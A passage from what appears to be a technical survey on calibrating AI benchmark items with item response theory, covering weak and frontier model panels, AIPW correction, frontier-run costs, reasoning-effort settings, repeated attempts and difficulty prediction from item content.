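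Some of the deterioration may have other causes, since the second experiment also had a third fewer source models and left out the 20% of models between the two groups. But evidence beyond this one split also suggests that the methods depend on having similar models. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each target and the sources got the same items right or wrong, after allowing for chance. For nearly every method except random sampling, errors were larger for targets that resembled the sources less.

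These modest IRT errors are in estimates of accuracy, not ability. Both calibrations in the earlier example reproduce the newcomer's 89% accuracy exactly, but their ability estimates differ by 1.5 logits. An evaluator who only wants to predict a model's full-benchmark score can therefore tolerate much worse item estimates than one who wants to place the model on an ability scale.

#### A correction that does not trust the panel

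Only one method beat random sampling on average in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). The evaluator gives the target a random sample of n of the benchmark's N items, then fits a regression that predicts the target's result on an item from the source models' results on that item. The estimate of its accuracy is

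average on tested items + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

Suppose a target model correctly answers 84% of 50 items sampled from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 84% for those 50 items but 80% for the other 950, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. The corrected estimate is 84 − 0.95 × 4, or 80.2%.

The predictions only adjust for a sample that happens to be easy or hard. If the source models are too weak to predict anything about the target, the adjustment is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the ordinary sample average. As the random sample grows, the estimate approaches the true accuracy, however poor the regression is. This protects a strong new model's score from the systematic errors that made the other regressions unreliable.

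The gain is modest, however. With 50 items, AIPW's error was on average 30% lower than that of random sampling when targets and sources covered the same range, and 13% lower when the targets were stronger. In the experiment with stronger targets, it did better than random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but with 200 items the average improvement was only 2%.

AIPW can reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual answers. With a correlation of 0.5 and a large benchmark, the variance falls by at most 25% and the typical error by 13%. A weak panel limits the correlation especially on hard items, because items that every source model fails have identical records and the regression must make the same prediction for all of them.

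Testing more items is often a simpler solution. For stronger targets, random sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the sample also beats every method when targets and sources cover the same range, but their averages don't fully support this. In that setting, the best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for random sampling with 100.

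### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

An evaluator can check whether a new model falls within the panel's range and create harder items if the model is above it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calls its version of this method Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It has separate scales for four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with several constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. "Ability" on these scales means a tendency to behave as intended, so a model can be far above the panel on one scale and below it on another.

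The calibration panel consists of nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempts every item 40 times, and a Rasch model estimates each item's difficulty from the results. Wang and colleagues keep only items that at least one panel model passes between 20% and 80% of the time, which leaves 183 to 416 "anchor" items per scale. They acknowledge that this method assumes the panel's abilities cover those of the models to be scored, and that nothing guarantees this for future models.

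Scores within the panel are very stable. When Wang and colleagues removed each model in turn, recalibrated the items and scored the removed model, its estimated ability never changed by more than 0.08 logits. This test included a mild case of scoring a model stronger than the remaining panel, because the strongest model was more than a logit above the next in the initial calibration for harmful requests. The result is encouraging, but the removed model's responses had already been used to select the items. Individual item difficulties were much less stable, with the largest shift on each scale between 10 and 14 logits. With hundreds of items, a few such errors have little effect on a model's score.

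Wang and colleagues then scored five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from families not in the panel. Of the 20 combinations of model and scale, six fell above the panel's range and one fell below it. For each combination, they compared an adaptive score, which uses a limited number of items, with a score from all the anchor items. The average gap between the two scores on each scale was 0.13 to 0.24 logits for models within the panel's range and 0.09 to 0.74 for those outside it. The 0.09 figure comes from a single model only 0.4 logits above the panel.

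The standard errors barely reflect this. With all the anchor items, they average about 0.02 to 0.03 logits on each scale, partly because 40 attempts at each item produce thousands of answers. Those answers don't correct errors in the item difficulties. Both scores use the same frozen difficulties and differ mainly in which items they include, so gaps of more than a logit, as in two of the seven cases, suggest that different items give very different ability estimates for the same model.

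The score from all the anchor items isn't the true ability either. It depends on difficulties estimated from the same nine models, so if those difficulties are wrong in the same direction, both scores can be wrong while agreeing with each other. The gaps between the scores measure inconsistency, so the actual errors could be larger.

#### Creating items for an out-of-range model

If a new model's adaptive estimate moves more than half a logit outside the panel's range and stays there, the procedure generates new items. It adds up to three complications, such as a length limit, to a basic request and searches for combinations that the new model passes about half the time. The search stops at about 50 items. The nine panel models then attempt these items, and only their answers determine the items' difficulties. Wang and colleagues score the new model again using the new items and either all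 the anchor items or only those from its adaptive test.

They report the results for six of the seven out-of-range cases:

| Model and behaviour | Panel's range | Before: all items / adaptive | After: all items / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 / 4.91 | 3.28 / 3.12 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 / 2.76 | 2.26 / 2.80 |
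| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 1.78 / 2.11 | 1.79 / 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, following instructions | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 / 1.28 | 1.76 / 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting pressure to agree | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 / 1.78 | 2.96 / 2.35 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, not refusing harmless requests | −1.27 to 0.81 | −2.20 / −1.81 | −2.22 / −2.34 |

The new items brought Falcon's two scores for refusing harmful requests from 1.3 logits apart to within 0.2. For phi-4 the gap hardly changed, and for Falcon's instruction following it widened from 0.1 to 0.2. The two final scores should converge somewhat even if the new difficulties are wrong, because they now share about 50 items.

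The coverage check can miss a model that is stronger than the panel. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an adaptive score of 1.78 for resisting pressure to agree, comfortably within the panel's range, but its score based on all the anchor items was 3.13, well above that of the strongest panel model. A check based on the adaptive score would not have flagged the need for new items. The errors that make an out-of-range model hard to score can also make it appear to be in range.

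The difficulty estimates for new items also depend on the old panel. Suppose the strongest panel model, with an ability of 1.05, passes a new item on four of its 40 attempts. Under the Rasch model, which fixes discrimination at 1, this implies a difficulty of about 3.2. If the item's true discrimination were 0.5, the same result would imply a difficulty of about 5.4. The new model passes the item about half the time, so its ability would be close to 3.2 in the first case and 5.4 in the second.

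Estimating discrimination from these nine models would not reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried the 2PL and found that it predicted withheld answers from the panel worse than the Rasch model did on all four scales. Many of its discrimination estimates hit the limits they had set to keep the values finite. The newcomer's own answers can't determine the difficulties either, because those answers depend only on the gap between its ability and each item's difficulty.

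## What frontier respondents add to a calibration

An evaluator who can afford frontier models can add them to the panel and refit the items. How much this helps depends on the item, the models already in the panel, and whether the evaluator has to estimate discrimination as well as difficulty. Because frontier answers are expensive, the number of cheap models needed to improve the calibration as much also matters.

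### Panels with a wide spread of ability

In the 2PL, responses from the models that give the most information about an item's difficulty give none about its discrimination, so Stocking recommended examinees of widely varying ability. She compared samples with ability variances of 1 and 4. The table makes the same comparison for 100 AI models with an average ability of 0 and items with a discrimination of 1, using the information formulas from the earlier sections.

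| Item difficulty | Standard error of | Panel variance 1 | Panel variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0 | a | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 3 | b | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| 3 | a | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The wider panel gives a slightly worse estimate of the middling item's difficulty, because fewer of its models have abilities close to 0. On the hard item, it more than halves the standard error of b. A panel with variance 1 would need about 490 models to match that precision.

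The shape of the ability distribution matters too. *An Investigation of Methods for Reducing Sampling Error in Certain IRT Procedures* (Stocking, Wingersky and Lord, 1983) found that a sample with evenly spread abilities calibrated items almost as precisely as a bell-shaped sample four times as large. It also favoured samples with two peaks. Both shapes put more respondents at the extremes than a bell curve does.

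To choose their 12-model panel, Sun and colleagues ranked models by overall position on a public leaderboard, divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals, took one model from each, and added a few from the top and bottom. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Twelve models are still very few, but a random twelve from the same leaderboard would probably have included fewer near the top and bottom.

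### The best respondents for a single item

D-optimality, a common criterion for choosing respondents to calibrate a single 2PL item, makes the joint region of uncertainty for a and b as small as possible. *Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests* (Ul Hassan and Miller, 2019) cites a 1983 result by Abdelbasit and Plackett that, under this criterion, half the respondents should have an ability of b − 1.543/a and half an ability of b + 1.543/a. The first group solves the item 17.6% of the time and the second 82.4%. Both abilities are close enough to the item's difficulty for the answers to be informative, and far enough apart to show how steeply the curve rises.

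For an item with a = 1 and b = 3, the two groups would have abilities of about 1.5 and 4.5. A hundred models divided this way would give standard errors of 0.26 for b and 0.17 for a.

Testers can rarely find enough people at the upper point, so Ul Hassan and Miller also derived the best design for a limited population. In one of their examples, a hard item with a = 1.6 and b = 2 is given to 35% of a population whose abilities are normally distributed (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best design gives the item to the 14% with abilities above about 1.09 and to another 21% with abilities between 0.04 and 0.61, who solve it 4% to 10% of the time. It leaves out people between the two groups, even though they solve the item more often than the lower group does, because they would add less to the estimate of the slope.

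A random sample would need 60% more examinees to match this design. If only 5% of the population can take the item, a random sample would need 144% more. With the same 5% limit, it would need 34% more for an item of middling difficulty (a = 1, b = 0.5). Choosing respondents carefully therefore reduces the required sample most on hard items.

Evaluators of AI models have even fewer strong respondents to choose from. The same reasoning suggests that they include every available strong model and spend the rest of the budget on models that occasionally solve the item, rather than on the weakest ones.

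These designs are circular because the best respondents depend on a and b, which the calibration is supposed to find. Ul Hassan and Miller start from a best guess and report that the designs still work unless the guess is badly wrong. The guess may well be badly wrong for an item that the whole panel fails, because the panel gives only a lower bound on its difficulty. Berger (1992), in *Sequential sampling designs for the two-parameter item response theory model*, instead chooses respondents in stages. For a benchmark, this could mean running one or two frontier models on the unsolved items, refitting, and only then deciding which other models to pay for.

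### Five frontier models and a hundred weak ones

Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 3, and the panel has fifty models at ability −1 and fifty at ability 1. The analyst knows these abilities but must estimate both item parameters. About one of the weaker fifty models will answer correctly, and about six of the stronger fifty. The standard errors are 1.38 for b and 0.58 for a, so the analyst can hardly tell a difficulty of 3 from one of 5.

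Adding five frontier models at ability 4, each with a 73% chance of solving the item, lowers the standard errors to 0.65 for b and 0.29 for a. The analyst would need about 355 more models like the first hundred to reach the same precision for b, so each frontier model replaces about 70 weak ones. Each replaces about 60 for estimating discrimination, a.

Frontier answers are this valuable mainly because the slope has to be estimated. The weak models' answers locate the lower end of the curve, and a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the ability at which the curve reaches 50%. A few answers from models above that point make the estimate less variable. If the analyst knew that a = 1, as the Rasch model assumes, each frontier model would replace only about three weak ones. An evaluator who uses the Rasch model will therefore see little reason to pay for frontier answers, but that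 conclusion depends on an assumption about the slope that the weak panel's answers can hardly test.

The added models don't have to be the very best available, as the next table shows for five models of different abilities.

| Ability of the five added models | Chance of success | Standard error of b | Weak models that each one replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 1.36 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.07 | 13 |
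| 3 | 50% | 0.75 | 47 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.65 | 71 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.80 | 39 |

Adding weaker respondents to the panel does not help calibrate this item. A model at ability 3 provides two thirds as much information about the item as one at ability 4, so an older, cheaper model may provide more information for the money. A model at ability 6 provides even less information because it is almost sure to succeed.

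These figures are averages from a large-sample approximation, and five models are a small sample. There is about a 20% chance that all five would solve the item, and the fit would then underestimate its difficulty and overestimate its slope.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the frontier models' abilities. If their true ability is 4 but the calibration puts them at 5, the same success rates give estimates of about b = 3.6 and a = 0.8, so a shared error of one logit moves the item's estimated difficulty by about 0.6.

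### When a frontier run is worth its price

Let V be the number of weak models that one frontier model replaces on an item, and let C be the price of a frontier answer divided by the price of a weak one. On precision alone, the frontier answer is the better buy when

V > C

The next table gives V for items of discrimination 1 and varying difficulty, with the same hundred weak models and five frontier models at ability 4.

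| Item difficulty | Standard error of b, weak panel | With five frontier models | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 71 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.86 | 240 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 470 |

At the list prices quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, C is about 190. By this rule, an evaluator should buy frontier answers for the items at difficulties 4 and 5 but not for the item at 3. Running a benchmark of items at difficulty 3 once would cost about $4,200 on the five frontier models and about $1,600 on the 355 extra weak ones. For an item at 0, a frontier answer would not be worth buying even at the weak model's price.

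The rule overstates how much weak models can contribute, for two reasons. First, 355 more weak models that behave independently may not exist. Many leaderboard entries are near-copies of one another, which is why Hofmann and colleagues dropped fine-tuned and merged models.

The second is that V measures only random error and assumes the 2PL is correct. If an item has a 60% ceiling, like the one described earlier, an analyst who used only weak models would be confident in the wrong curve, no matter how many models they used. If a few frontier models kept failing an item they should find easy, the analyst would at least have reason to suspect the curve. An evaluator who plans to score strong models should therefore be willing to pay somewhat more for frontier answers than the rule allows.

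### Running frontier models only on the hard items

Because V is close to zero on easy items, an evaluator can save money by giving frontier models only the hard ones. Ul Hassan and Miller's designs do something similar. When examinees are divided between the hard item described above and the item at 0.5, the best design gives the hard item to everyone with ability above 1.51.

Suppose the hardest fifth of a benchmark's items uses two fifths of the tokens. A $4,200 budget that pays for five full frontier runs would then pay for twelve runs on only those items. If twelve suitable frontier models exist, using them instead of five reduces the standard error of b in the worked example from 0.65 to 0.45.

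The saving makes it harder to measure the frontier models' own abilities. If they answer only items that the weak panel could not calibrate, their responses cannot show how far their abilities are from the panel's. They also need to answer some anchors, which are shared items that the panel has calibrated well. Thirty anchors of difficulty 0 would measure a model at ability 4 with a standard error of about 1.4, while thirty of difficulty 2 would reduce the error to about 0.6. The best anchors are therefore the hardest items that a fair number of panel models solve.

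Wingersky and Lord studied a similar arrangement, in which two groups of examinees take different tests that share a few questions, called an anchor test. Their results favoured very short anchor tests. This may not carry over to a frontier group of five models, because a few lucky or unlucky answers would shift the whole group's estimated ability.

#### When the gaps can be ignored

Targeted administration leaves many empty cells in the response matrix, so IRT programs compute the likelihood from the observed answers only. This is safe if, given the data in the fit, whether an answer is missing does not depend on what the answer would have been. An evaluator meets this condition by deciding in advance to skip the easy items, or by using the weak panel's answers to choose the hard ones.

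The weak panel's answers must stay in the fit when the frontier models' answers are added. Some items look hard because the panel was unlucky, and its failures on them are part of the evidence about their difficulty. Calibrating the hard items on the frontier models' answers alone would also discard the data on the lower half of each item's curve.

The program must also allow the two groups to have different average abilities. Suppose frontier models answer only hard items, weak models answer only easy ones, and each group solves half of its items. A program that assumes all the models' abilities come from one bell curve would give both sets of items about the same difficulty. Anchors and a separate average for each group prevent this.

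*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) warns that stable estimates need enough overlap, and its experiments required at least two items per system and three systems per item. That is only a minimum for running the calculation, as three answers would give very little information about a hard item. In simulations of AI response matrices, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimates became less accurate as the share of missing answers grew. It tested gaps that were completely random, followed a structure or depended on the missing answers themselves. The popular program py-irt did consistently worse than the others, and another, mirt, failed to converge on some of the data.

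Missing responses are harder to ignore when the model causes them, because it may refuse, run out of time or hit its length limit most often on the items it would have got wrong. On GIM, the 820-problem reasoning benchmark of Patel and colleagues, between 0% and about 13% of attempts returned nothing usable, depending on the model configuration. Some of the highest rates came from models set to reason at length. Patel and colleagues treat these attempts as missing because most have technical causes.

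Patel and colleagues treat failures to return an answer as missing, and they give a good example in favour of this choice. GPT-5.4 fails to return an answer more often at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below, which lowers its average score from 0.620 to 0.616. With the failures treated as missing, its estimated ability is slightly higher at the top setting (1.23 against 1.21), and they found by inspection that its completed answers there were at least as good. But harder problems prompt longer reasoning, which causes more timeouts. If 10% of attempts on an item are treated as missing and all of them would have been wrong, a true success rate of 50% appears as 56%, and the item looks about 0.2 logits too easy.

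### GIM, a panel with frontier models

GIM calibrates its items with a panel that includes strong closed models, among them GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of its 53 test configurations, 52 pair a model with a reasoning setting, and the other comes from a pilot study of people working with AI.

Even in this panel, every configuration fails the items with difficulties above 5, which Patel and colleagues describe as a reserve for future models. The best model configuration has an ability of about 1.63, while the middle 90% of item difficulties run from about −3.3 to 10.3, and the hardest item is near 14.9. The strongest model gets a perfect score on only about 39% of the problems.

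The difficulties in this reserve depend heavily on the scoring formula. GIM gives partial credit, so Patel and colleagues convert each score between 0 and 1 to a logit and fit a straight line, a(θ − b), with a small adjustment for each AI judge. They first move every score slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the logits finite, so a score of zero becomes a logit of −6.9. If every configuration scored zero on an item with a = 1, the item's difficulty would be about 6.9 logits above the panel's average ability.

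Patel and colleagues varied the size of this adjustment a hundredfold and found the item estimates essentially unchanged. That can be true of the benchmark as a whole, but for an item that every respondent fails, the same calculation would give about 4.6 at one end of their range and 9.2 at the other. Adding frontier models raises the difficulty at which items become all-fail, but above that level the estimates depend on the method, as they do with a weak panel.

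Discrimination is highest for items near difficulty 0 and falls off towards both extremes. Patel and colleagues call this pattern partly mechanical, because an item that every configuration fails has no variation from which to estimate a slope. In GIM's scoring formula, a better answer raises a model's ability in proportion to the item's frozen discrimination. The first model to solve a reserve item with a = 0.5 would therefore gain half as much as it would from the same improvement on an item with a = 1. Refitting the items with the new model included would be fairer than scoring it on the old estimates.

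### Removing one model or the whole top group

Patel and colleagues tested their calibration by removing each of the 47 configurations whose results they publish in turn, refitting all the items on the rest, and scoring the removed configuration with the new item estimates.

| Change in the removed configuration's ability | Logits |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.024 |
| 95th percentile | 0.053 |
| Largest | 0.063 |

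They had set a change of 0.3 logits as the sign of a failed calibration, and no configuration came close. The changes were also smaller than the noise between repeated runs, where a single run's estimate differed from the average by up to 0.30. The largest changes came at the top and bottom of the ability range, where a removed configuration has fewer neighbours.

This is good evidence that no single configuration determines the scale. It is a much weaker test of range restriction, because removing one strong configuration leaves the others in place. When GPT-5.4 at its highest setting is removed, the same model at the next setting remains, only 0.02 logits lower. In the worked example above, removing one of the five frontier models raises the standard error of b from 0.65 to 0.70, while removing all five raises it to 1.38.

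Other single-model tests have the same limit. Sun and colleagues removed each of their 12 models in turn on the benchmarks without agents, and the new difficulties always correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher. Land and Bikel refitted their 114-model panel without GPT-5.4 and found a rank correlation of 0.999 between the old and new orderings of suspicious items. Wang and colleagues found that removing one of nine models sometimes moved item difficulties by more than ten logits. They caution that agreement in rank does not guarantee a stable scale, and they leave replacing whole panels to future work.

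Bowyer and colleagues come closest to removing the top group. In the test mentioned earlier, they predicted the scores of the strongest 30% of models from 30 source models, drawn from either the weakest 50% or the weakest 70%. In a separate test, they held out one model family, such as Qwen or Llama, at every ability level. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points when each method used a tenth of the questions.

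| Method | Sources cover the same range | Weakest 50% | Weakest 70% | One family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Regression on selected questions | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Removing the strong models nearly doubled GP-IRT's error, which made it worse than averaging a random sample of questions. Holding out a model family had little effect. This suggests that a calibration panel doesn't need a model from every leading developer, as long as some of its models are about as strong as the ones to be scored.

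Models just below the strongest 30% were a poor substitute for that group. GP-IRT did hardly better with the weakest 70% of models than with the weakest 50%, and the difference is within the noise. The regression improved more but still did far worse than with a random sample.

The models came from a leaderboard of open-weight models, so the "strongest 30%" were not frontier models. Also, the outcome was a predicted score, which gives only indirect evidence about item parameters.

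### Reasoning-effort settings as extra respondents

Many recent models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, so an evaluator can run one model at several settings and count each as a separate respondent. Patel and colleagues do this for GIM, with 35 configurations of 11 models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) likewise counts each pairing of a model and a test condition as a respondent on ACPBench-Hard, a set of planning problems.

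Varying the settings does spread out the abilities in a panel. Going from low to high effort raised the ability of Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92 logits and that of GPT-5.4 by 0.62, gaps as large as those between some neighbouring model families. Turning reasoning off lowered Gemma 4 31B from 0.17 to −0.85. But the extra settings mostly add respondents below a developer's best result. At the top of the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from its highest setting.

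Rows from the same model are not independent, however. IRT assumes that once ability is taken into account, one respondent's success on an item says nothing about another's. Two settings of one model share the same training, so if the model has learned a false fact, it will probably fail the item at every setting. A standard correction for such clusters divides the number of rows by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

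where k is the number of settings per model and ρ is the correlation between their answers that ability and difficulty do not explain. With 35 configurations from 11 models and a correlation of 0.5, the panel has the precision of about 17 independent respondents. If the five frontier rows in the worked example were five settings of one model with the same correlation, they would count as about 1.7 models, and the standard error of b would be about 0.93 instead of 0.65.

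Effort settings can also distort discrimination estimates, because more reasoning helps on some problems more than others. On GIM, going from low to high effort raised ability by an average of 0.81 logits on problems labelled temporal reasoning but only 0.33 on those labelled geography. If most of a panel's spread in ability came from effort settings, geography items would seem to discriminate less than half as strongly as temporal reasoning items, even if both kinds separated different models equally well.

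The extra rows are still worth having, especially since a low-effort run of a strong model is cheaper than a high-effort one. But an analyst who computes standard errors by resampling the panel should resample whole models, with all their settings, rather than individual rows. Leave-one-out tests should likewise remove all of a model's settings at once.

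## Calibrating hard items without frontier respondents

An evaluator who cannot run frontier models can look for evidence about the hardest items in further attempts by the panel's models, credit for partial solutions, the items' content, or human results. This evidence can help place an item on the difficulty scale, but it does not directly show how often a strong model would solve the item.

### Repeated attempts by panel models

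A model that solves an item 1% of the time will almost always look unable to solve it if it gets only one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 299 attempts. For other low success rates, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the rate.

| Success rate | Item's difficulty above the model's ability (a = 1) | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
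|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 29 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2,995 |

One success still gives a poor estimate of the success rate. Estimating a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points takes about 1,100 attempts.

At the list prices used earlier, one answer from the frontier model costs as much as about 190 from the cheap one, so 300 attempts with the cheap model cost more. For agent tasks, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) assumes about 100,000 input tokens per attempt, so 300 attempts at one task would use about 30 million. The 17 agent benchmarks it studies average only 1.2 attempts per agent and task. Repeated sampling therefore makes most sense when frontier models are unavailable at any price, for instance because the items must stay on the evaluator's own computers.

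Attempts by the same model are also far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and success rates depended only on the model and on how long the task takes people. Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian also let a model's success rate on a particular task vary around the rate expected from its ability and the task's difficulty.

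This variation matters a lot when successes are rare. If the predicted rate is 1% and the correlation between runs is 0.1, their formula implies that one model making 300 attempts has only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers that to 6%. In most such cases the model's own success rate on the item is practically zero, so further attempts do not help. If 300 independent models made one attempt each, the chance of at least one success would be 95%.

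The evaluator also has to keep the rare successes in the data. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as having solved a METR task if it succeeds in at least half of its runs, so one success in eight is recorded as a failure. Fitting to the number of successes and attempts, with an allowance for correlation between runs, avoids this loss.

Some rare successes will be false. If an automatic judge wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, 300 attempts at an impossible item will produce about three apparent successes. On multiple-choice questions, correct guesses make a 1% solve rate undetectable. When successes are rare, the evaluator can inspect all of them by hand.

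Even a perfectly measured 1% success rate gives only one point on the item's curve, so, like the earlier 2% solve rate, it cannot separate discrimination from difficulty. Repeated attempts by a second model whose ability is one unit higher would help. Its success rate would be 1.6% if a = 0.5, 2.7% if a = 1 and 6.9% if a = 2, and 1,000 attempts would usually be enough to distinguish them. But with only two models, if one is better at this item than its ability predicts by one logit, the estimated discrimination is off by 1, however many attempts the evaluator runs. Even a correct slope at the bottom of the curve would not show whether there is a ceiling at the top.

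### Partial credit

Partial scores, such as GIM's rubric scores, can vary on an item that no model fully solves, because some models get further than others. Liu and colleagues split each of 38 machine-learning competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark into three items: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry, and winning a medal. If no model in a panel wins a medal, the first two items can still show which models come closer.

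The graded response model, an extension of the 2PL, gives each level k of an item its own difficulty but the same discrimination:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The panel's results at the lower levels can therefore determine a. This helps with the top level even if nobody reaches it, because failures there put a lower bound on its difficulty, and that bound depends on a. Liu and colleagues instead treat the three levels as separate items, which loses the link between them and counts overlapping evidence more than once, since an entry that wins a medal must also be valid.

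Evaluators can learn more about a multi-step task by giving the panel correct solutions to the early steps. Suppose models at ability 0 complete the first step 50% of the time, the second 20% of the time once they have done the first, and the third 10% of the time once they have done both. They complete the whole task 1% of the time. If all 100 panel models receive correct solutions to the first two steps, about ten will complete the third, which is enough to roughly estimate that step's difficulty.

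If each step follows a Rasch curve and the steps are independent for a model of given ability, a model at ability 4 would complete the whole task 79% of the time. A single Rasch curve through the same 1% predicts 35%. The higher figure is right only if the steps are independent. A model that does all the work itself may build on its own subtle mistakes, and a stronger model may complete the task through different steps.

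Partial credit can also measure something other than the ability to solve the item. Submitting a valid entry mostly tests whether a model can follow a competition's rules, and a model may earn rubric points for clearly explaining a method that does not work. The discrimination estimated from the lower levels would then be wrong for full success. On items that some panel models solve, the evaluator can check whether the lower levels and full success give similar discriminations. If they do, the assumption is more plausible for the unsolved items, though these may be unsolved because they need an insight that the early steps do not.

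### Difficulty predicted from content

Another approach estimates a new item's difficulty without any answers to it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes two versions for coding tasks. The first converts a task's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns how those numbers relate to difficulty on tasks that agents have already attempted. The second starts by having a language model grade each task on a rubric, for example on how much specialist knowledge it requires.

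*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading questions, but describes the method as untested for multi-step reasoning, open-ended answers and interactive tasks. Krsteski and Meyer's results, published a few months later, suggest that it works much less well on such tasks. On 5,230 agent tasks, their best set of features reached a rank correlation of 0.40 with the difficulty estimated from agents' results when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it included none. *Messier* (2026), by the same two researchers and others, found that a predictor using task descriptions did only slightly better than giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty, although it did pick up some differences within benchmarks.

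A correlation of 0.4 removes little uncertainty. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 3 logits, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 2.7, compared with 1.9 if the correlation were 0.77. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their predictions use 25 times fewer tokens than running ten agents on each task.

They also show that a useless predictor can score well on AUC, a popular accuracy measure. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715 because stronger agents succeed more often. An evaluator should therefore check how well a predictor ranks tasks within a benchmark, as well as how well it predicts individual successes.

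#### Language models as judges of difficulty

General-purpose language models can also rate an item's difficulty directly. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten of them to rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale of 1 to 10. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and the official difficulties, which are based on students' answers, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Root-mean-square errors ranged from 1.40 to 2.25 points, all worse than the 1.19 from giving every question the average difficulty.

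Each of the ten models underestimated difficulty by a nearly uniform amount. This was about one point for most models, 1.8 for GPT-4o and three for o3. Since 1.5 points correspond to one unit of b on the exam's scale, o3's ratings were about two units too low. Adding a constant to each model's ratings corrects this without changing the order of the ratings, and cut o3's average error across prompts from 3.5 points to 1.8. But errors remained on the hardest quarter of the questions, on science and mathematics, and on questions with images.

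The correction also requires questions of known difficulty. If nobody solves a benchmark's hardest items, the evaluator would have to estimate the constant on easier items and assume it applies to the hard ones. The models Brant and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may judge difficulty better. But *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reviews several approaches to predicting the difficulty of medical exam questions, including combinations of methods, and concludes that accurate prediction from the question alone remains hard.

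#### Predicting discrimination

Discrimination is even harder to predict. *Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers* (2026) gives two likely reasons: discrimination depends on how the chance of success changes with ability rather than on the overall success rate, and the estimates a predictor learns from are less precise.

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 language models to predict the discrimination of 793 English reading questions, using four prompts each. Among questions for students at the same level, the median rank correlation with the measured values was 0.012. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt, a GPT-5.5 one chosen after the results were known, reached 0.172. Showing three of the models example questions with known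 values helped them match the usual range of values but not identify which questions discriminate better. Predictors trained on the text did no better within a level.

Treating the 42 models as test-takers worked somewhat better. Chen and colleagues correlated the models' success on each question with their success on the others. The resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.231 with those for students, which is still too weak to replace testing on students. The method also cannot help with questions that every model fails, because the correlation for those questions is undefined, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero.

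#### Can annotation replace a panel?

Some researchers think rubrics can largely replace the panel. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that language models can now cheaply rate, on an explicit scale, how much of a particular ability an item demands. An evaluator can then measure a model's ability from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. This would solve the two main problems with a weak panel, because the scale does not depend on which other models took the test and even items that nobody solves can be placed on it.

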